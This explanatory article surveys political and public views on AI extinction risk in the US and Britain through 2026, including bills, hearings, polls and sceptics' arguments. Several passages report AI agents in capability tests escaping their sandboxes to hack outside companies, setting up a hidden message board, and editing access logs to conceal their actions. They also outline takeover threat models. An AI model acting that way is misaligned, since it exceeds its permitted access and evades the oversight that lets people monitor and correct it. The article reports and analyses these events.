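# Public and political views on AI extinction risk, and the effect of how politicians describe it

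## How AI extinction became a political question

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning about it, and by September 2026 reporters were asking the president of the United States whether it worried him. Politicians now disagree sharply about the risk. Donald Trump has called the fear a hoax, while some members of Congress have drafted a bill to ban the kind of AI that the warnings are about. Polls find that most Americans are at least somewhat worried. Most of the evidence on these views comes from the United States, with a smaller share from Britain.

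People who warn that AI could cause human extinction expect AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. They also expect AI to do much of this work, with each generation of models helping to design and train the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They say nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intended, a problem known as alignment. A superintelligent system with other aims might act in ways that killed everyone, and people might be unable to stop it because it could outmanoeuvre them. In other versions of the claim, the danger comes from a person using AI, for instance to make a biological weapon.

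"Existential risk" is a wider term than extinction risk, since it also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. "Superintelligence" has had a second meaning since September 2026, when the Trump administration adopted it as its official name for AI in general, so the word in a White House document may refer to ordinary AI. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. The label is mostly hostile, though people who warn about AI themselves sometimes apply it to others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained in a January 2026 essay that the "doomerism" that peaked in 2023 and 2024 was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also argued there that real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023.

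### From the 2023 statement to the call for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed, one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as should dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

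Who signed the statement mattered more than its wording. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

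The center explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The short statement contained neither a probability nor a policy, so a professor who wanted AI companies to stop and an executive who intended to carry on could both sign it. Doubts about motive surfaced the same day, when editors at the Los Angeles Times ended the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) by asking whether this was a marketing ploy.

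Governments first took up the subject as a matter of safety, at summits in Britain and South Korea. The tone changed at the next summit, in Paris. On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, 2025). His main warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), was that excessive regulation could cripple a growing industry. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

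Eight months later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went further than its earlier demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 700 people had signed, according to Space Daily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the names the institute put forward did not include the company heads who had signed in 2023. They did include figures from both ends of American politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry.

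*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that now appears on the institute's website under a later date, lists the institute's reasons, with lost jobs first and human extinction last. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, saw the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Since 2023, the campaign had become broader and more specific about policy, and extinction was now one of several concerns.

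### July to September 2026

The events that brought the question to the White House took about eight weeks. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported an intrusion into its systems. The intruder was an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out many steps by itself. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

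Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual guardrails lowered, inside a closed test environment. The models exploited a weakness in another vendor's software, reached the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's database to find secret information they could use in the test. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three versions of its Claude models had compromised the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

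OpenAI had prompted its models to look for complex lines of attack, so the hacking itself was no surprise. People were alarmed because the models chose real targets outside the test. That is evidence about how well the companies control their systems, but it supports the extinction claim only indirectly, since nobody was hurt and the models were far short of superintelligence. Politicians still took notice, and in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing and international cooperation "to keep people safe from absolute disaster".

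On 28 July employees of companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 of them signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei signed it too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

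The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some later accounts overstate this request. By September, The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) described it as a call for Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. In August, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

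Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

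The figure in the story came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led its alignment science team. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He credited Anthropic with a sincere effort but conceded, The Standard reported, that it had no plan so far for getting an AI system that is smarter than people to obey its makers. Hubinger presented the figure as his personal opinion, with no calculation that outsiders could check.

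Both men also qualified their warnings, but the qualifications were less widely reported. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger says that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon says that the worst they can do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. They fear systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

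Reporters asked Trump as he left Dallas on Thursday 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction. He said, "No, I don't have any." *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his worry was that the United States might fail to "win AI", and that he put its lead over China at about a year.

Two days later, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than the ones in that attack, but no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse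 to follow as capabilities grew.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

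Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, head of the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In it, he repeated that he thought a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable".

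### Framing, party cues, salience and dismissive language

In public opinion research, framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations come to mind before others. Vance's Paris speech, which presented AI as an opportunity, is an example. Listeners will probably think first of growth and foreign rivals if AI is introduced as an opportunity, and of accidents if it is introduced as a safety problem.

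A party cue is a signal from a political leader that shows supporters which position their side takes. On 9 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, publicly agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Supporters of Sanders who had never thought about superintelligence could learn their side's position from this and adopt it without weighing any argument for it. The statement of October 2025 gave a much more confused cue, because Bannon and Rice had both signed it.

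Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank problems, as distinct from what they believe about it. In June 2023, days after the one-sentence statement came out, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults online whether they agreed with it. The group estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement, and that 68% worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. These results illustrate how someone can endorse a grave warning and give it little weight, though the comparison is rough because a person can expect a catastrophe late in the century without worrying about AI in their daily life.

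Dismissive language rejects the warning by attacking its source or motive. "Hoax" is the clearest case, because calling the warning a hoax accuses the people who give it of deceit without addressing their reasons. Reasoned scepticism responds to the argument. For example, in his September essay, Amodei says he thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. A supporter of that pause can dispute these reasons with evidence.

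A rough test is to remove everything about the speaker and see whether a reason remains. Some remarks are still hard to classify. Trump's "No, I don't have any" insults nobody but contains no reason, so it is a flat denial that also serves as a party cue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a remark about interests when he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and that objection would stand even if Anthropic had no shares to sell.

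Questions about motive can be reasonable. Outsiders cannot recompute Hubinger's 10% estimate, so they have to decide how far to trust him, and it is fair to ask what his employer stands to gain. Asking this becomes dismissive when it is the only response to his estimate.

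## Politicians who treat the risk as credible

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the floor of the US Senate. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), the declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. But Sanders explained, more fully than most politicians have, why someone with no training in computer science might take the risk of extinction seriously.

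### The argument from precaution

Sanders openly relied on other people's judgement. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he told the Senate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. He also cited Musk, who thinks it "unlikely" that humans will still control AI in ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Both forecasts are pessimistic, but they can't be combined into one number because Hinton's is about extinction and Musk's is about control.

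The companies' own warnings probably carry more weight with a lay audience, since businesses rarely say that their products might kill their customers. Sanders wrote in September that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward" (NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026)). Some of them have also said they would slow down if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The best reason for a law rather than a promise is that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would stop all the American companies together.

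Sanders's office understated what the companies had done. It argued in September that they had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks the month before. Shortly before the December speech, Anthropic said it would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened safety measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described the same announcement as a bigger step, a halt to developing Anthropic's most advanced models.

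In the speech, Sanders compared AI to unsafe toys and to restaurants that make customers ill, both of which the authorities would deal with at once. According to Common Dreams, he argued that anyone who calls him an alarmist is in effect relying on the "decency" and "honesty" of a few very rich owners. This is partly an attack on the owners' motives, but if no law applies, safety depends on restraint that nobody can enforce, whatever their motives are.

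He also conceded that the experts' fears might be "misplaced", but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had made the same argument in September. He said that if AI could become a separate species superior to humans, Congress should take the danger seriously even at a probability of 1%, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report based on NBC's coverage.

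A politician can think extinction very unlikely and still vote to pause AI development, even using Kennedy's figure of 1%. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year. If a pause halved the risk to 0.5%, it would save 41 million lives in expectation. That is far more than would be lost if the pause also delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people.

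The standard objection is that this multiplication makes a priority of any imagined disaster that kills everyone, however thin the evidence, including disasters that the precaution itself could cause. Suppose an American pause let a less careful country build superintelligence first, and that this raised the risk from 1% to 1.5%. By the same multiplication, the pause would cause 41 million expected deaths. Nobody has measured either effect. Constantin reports that Trump worries about losing to China, which could support this objection, though Trump did not present it as a point about extinction.

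Supporters of precaution can answer the first half fairly well. Some of the people building the technology put the risk above 10%, which distinguishes it from an invented disaster. The second half is harder to answer because it depends on what other governments would do, which an American law cannot determine.

There is also reason to be wary of experts' low estimates. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, told British parliamentarians in December 2025 that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders had put it at 8%. Systems from two companies did so by that deadline. This example covers only one competition and is not direct evidence about extinction risk.

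### What AI researchers say when someone asks all of them

Politicians mostly quote individual scientists, and those who speak out may not be typical. Surveys are the obvious remedy, and AI Impacts, a research organisation, has run several. Its 2023 round drew answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them put the probability that AI causes human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. The median of 5% is therefore a figure for existential risk, which is broader than extinction, and a politician who quotes it as the chance that everybody dies is misquoting it. The figure is also becoming dated, since AI Impacts published a further round in September 2026.

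Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully before picking a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how people would die.

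Katja Grace, who co-led the study, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. To address an earlier complaint that too few people took part, her team had invited more researchers from more conferences. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that has paid for campaigns about existential risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

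Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the questions that contained them, but the extinction question, as Scientific American describes it, simply asked about AI. His doubt about careful analysis is more damaging, because the median of 2,778 guesses is still a guess. AI Impacts also invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom roughly one in seven replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. The survey is still good evidence that concern extends well beyond the handful of scientists whom senators quote, though it is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

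### What members of Congress have done

Sanders warned about AI's threat to jobs before he warned about extinction. In October 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In his opinion piece *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he added a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In March 2026 he proposed halting the construction of data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The first finding in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophe. By December he had what Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, calls a political playbook, with human survival at its centre.

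On 3 September, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements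 with other countries to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Matching people at a broad range of tasks is far easier than outperforming the best of them at nearly everything, and a prosecutor might argue that some AI on sale today already matches people in this way. Their press release, reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the narrower "exceeds" and "across most domains". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when a set of improvements had become unacceptable.

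Several people who build AI endorsed the bill anyway. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Gioino reports that he is in line to chair the health, education, labor and pensions committee, which would let him hold hearings but not control Commerce. If the bill passed, it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

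Hinton put the case to members of Congress in person on 16 September, at a closed briefing that Sanders hosted. He told reporters afterwards that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place, and he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, there is no sworn testimony or transcript (HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026)), and the public knows only what participants told the press. Sanders invited both parties, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came.

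Kennedy and others favour a more modest remedy, the "kill switch". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but a single objection, from Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, stopped it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told NBC that he hoped to take up a bill on catastrophic risks but was unsure whether the parties would agree, SBS reports.

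A ban and a kill switch rest on different views of the danger. A kill switch helps if people notice a problem in time and the system cannot stop them from using it. Those who expect superintelligence to outwit its makers doubt both conditions, so they want to stop anyone from building it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed another approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require companies to submit their most advanced models to a government programme that tests for signs of loss of control before release.

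Outside Congress, Steve Bannon is the best-known figure on the right to back a prohibition. He signed the October 2025 statement, and Curi writes that Sanders has worked with "unlikely allies", including Bannon. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). This was a break with the president, but the party has more than 250 members in Congress, and a lawmaker who takes AI's "risks" seriously may be thinking only of dangers such as hacking, not extinction.

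### Britain and the European Commission

British parliamentarians have discussed extinction at some length, but this has led to little legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on superintelligence on 17 December 2025. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP who had just received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had read only the introduction, asked two professors how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered "Eleven," according to the uncorrected transcript of the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

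Yampolskiy said no company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. He wanted governments to treat the technology like weapons of mass destruction. He also wanted companies to build narrow tools for specific problems such as protein folding instead of general systems. When asked about preparing, he said bunkers would not help.

Mollick, the sceptic of the two professors, rated his concern at four or five. He added that the worry could be reasonable whether or not he was right, and told the committee, "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s". This is the argument from precaution again, made by someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming. Both professors' numbers are ratings of concern, not probabilities.

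The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, according to a May 2026 assessment co-written by lgonza. Its writers credit both debates to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. They declare a conflict of interest, as their organisation works with ControlAI. Such debates put peers' views on the record and oblige a minister to reply, but do not change the law.

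Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with input from ControlAI. A cross-party group tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including Swayne. The Commons had not considered it by the start of May.

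lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. That is true of only one part of it, a duty on the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. The shutdown power itself would suit a cyberattack just as well. An MP could support NC12 without believing that AI might kill everyone, and that may be why it attracted names from three parties.

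The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was early to repeat the warning, reading out the one-sentence extinction statement in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Constantin reports that the Commission called for global rules on AI in September 2026, as Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping. Such rules would answer the objection that one country's pause only helps its rivals, provided the rivals signed up and complied.

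### How many legislators believe it

This evidence doesn't show how many legislators think AI might cause human extinction. Votes would be the best evidence because they have consequences, but Sanders's bill had not reached a vote, and neither had NC12 by early May. Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill shows only what Paul thought. Even a vote would be hard to interpret. Sanders's bill, for example, also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and a new federal department, and a member could support or oppose it because of any of those.

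ControlAI reported that 93 British MPs and peers had signed its statement by May 2026, but this count doesn't show how many politicians consider the extinction risk credible. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Signatories themselves agree that superintelligent systems would compromise security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI, so someone who thinks extinction far-fetched could honestly sign. Other politicians may fear extinction but never sign.

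Speeches give more detail, but politicians choose what to say and to whom. A House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," which could reflect a fear of extinction or of ordinary hacking. Casar said that superintelligence could "kill countless numbers of people", which falls short of saying it could kill everyone. Politicians who doubt the risk also have less reason to make a speech about it, so counting speeches probably overstates how many believe in it.

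A confidential survey of a representative sample would avoid most of these problems. YouGov ran one on AI for the research network Appraise, questioning 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The topics Appraise lists include jobs, fairness, disinformation and regulators' ability to oversee AI, but not extinction. The survey was also too early to capture much of the reaction to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which was published on 30 May, the day before the survey closed.

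The survey had 108 respondents, so its margin of error is roughly nine percentage points. The 2024 general election has since replaced about half the members of the House of Commons. No later representative survey of legislators in Britain or the United States seems to have covered extinction.

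## The case that the warnings are exaggerated or manufactured

Some critics give technical or strategic reasons for thinking the extinction warnings are mistaken. Others say that somebody profits from the alarm. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until May 2026 and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has argued both, sometimes in the same conversation. Engineers can test claims about what AI models can do, but assessing claims about motive requires evidence about money, timing and behaviour.

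### Technical and economic grounds for doubt

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the best-known scientist who rejects their warnings. He expects large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to stall well short of human intelligence. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, and LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors must therefore pile up. If each fragment has a probability e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n fragments stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-fragment answer would be right less than 1% of the time. LeCun also thinks text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works or how to plan in it. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of system.

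The formula holds only if no error can be corrected. A model that checks its work can correct mistakes, and the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote proofs much longer than 500 fragments. LeCun's claim about text has also held up poorly. In January 2022 he said that no text model, however powerful, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models trained on text were answering such questions. He may still be right that language models will stall before reaching superintelligence, but the danger would then depend on the design that replaces them, and LeCun is trying to build one that reaches human level.

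He is also calm because he thinks intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, he says, and engineers can build machines that lack this drive and have fixed limits on what they do. The usual reply is that a machine could be dangerous without any such wish, because computers, money and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal. The Hugging Face attack is a small example, in which the agents were trying to pass a test. According to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*, around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a hidden message board to work on the test together, and agents edited access logs to conceal their actions.

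Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to make reliable products and institutions have to reorganise around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little unless people connect it to bank accounts or machinery. They say people can restrict its access and monitor it, as they do with other hazardous equipment.

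The best reply is that those delays apply to customers. AI companies use their own models immediately, including to build the next ones, so the capabilities inside a company could be far more advanced than those the rest of the economy has adopted. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came out of a company's own testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a leaky test environment is an ordinary engineering fault with ordinary remedies. The main question is whether those remedies could keep up if AI did most of the work of improving AI, which nobody has yet seen happen in full.

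The two also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no similar past cases or accepted theory to base them on. This is a fair objection to treating Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. But it doesn't support a low figure, because an unjustified number may be too low as easily as too high.

Sacks based his sceptical case on the AI market when he wrote on X in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". One fear was that a single model would pull ahead and dominate everything. He pointed out that five major American companies were instead competing hard, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He allowed that this could change. His evidence counts against a takeover by one dominant system, but much less against the fear in Amodei's September essay that competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety.

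### Losing to China as the larger danger

Many people in the Trump administration think that falling behind China would be worse than anything the warnings describe. This argument holds only if China will not slow down, an American slowdown would let it take the lead, and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than the risk of going fast. Sacks made the first two points in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying of China that if America pauses all development, "they will race ahead. It's pretty clear they're not going to stop." In January 2026 he had warned that America could lose the race through pessimism, according to Fortune (2026).

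Decent evidence supports the first premise. Beijing dismissed the September calls for safeguards, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. But refusing to slow down unilaterally does not rule out an agreement. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, cites a Chinese state news agency report that Xi told Trump their countries could discuss AI's risks and work together to prevent its misuse.

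The second premise depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is about a year, as Constantin reports Trump estimated, a six-month slowdown would leave half of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees less room for a slowdown. He said that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but lack guardrails, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

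The third premise is the weakest. If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters little which country builds it first. The premise makes sense for someone who thinks that loss of control is very unlikely, or that American companies would build superintelligence much more safely than Chinese ones. Bessent's point about guardrails gives some support to the second belief, though it concerns today's models. The China argument doesn't show that the extinction risk is small, since a person could accept all three premises and still think the risk is 10%.

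### Claims that the alarm serves someone's interest

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, using an economist's story about Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers" backed the ban because they would profit from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the sincere campaigners against AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want a government-protected cartel.

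In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast page from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, made the same charge against "certain AI companies". By August 2026 Sacks was criticising a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is very favourable to Sacks, adds that such a costly system could keep new companies out.

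Another claim is that the warnings are advertising, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In May 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic tended "to grab headlines by making the most sensationalist version" of concerns that could be legitimate. He called loss of control over superintelligence one of the "legitimate things to worry about" but said companies were hyping it beyond the evidence. An opinion piece published by dossier.today after the November elections complained about Amodei's "doomer signaling" as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and asked why the companies keep building if the dangers are so grave.

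Sacks's theory of a funded network extends beyond the companies to wealthy donors and the groups they support. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on these donors and groups, which he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She counted hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence that the money had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

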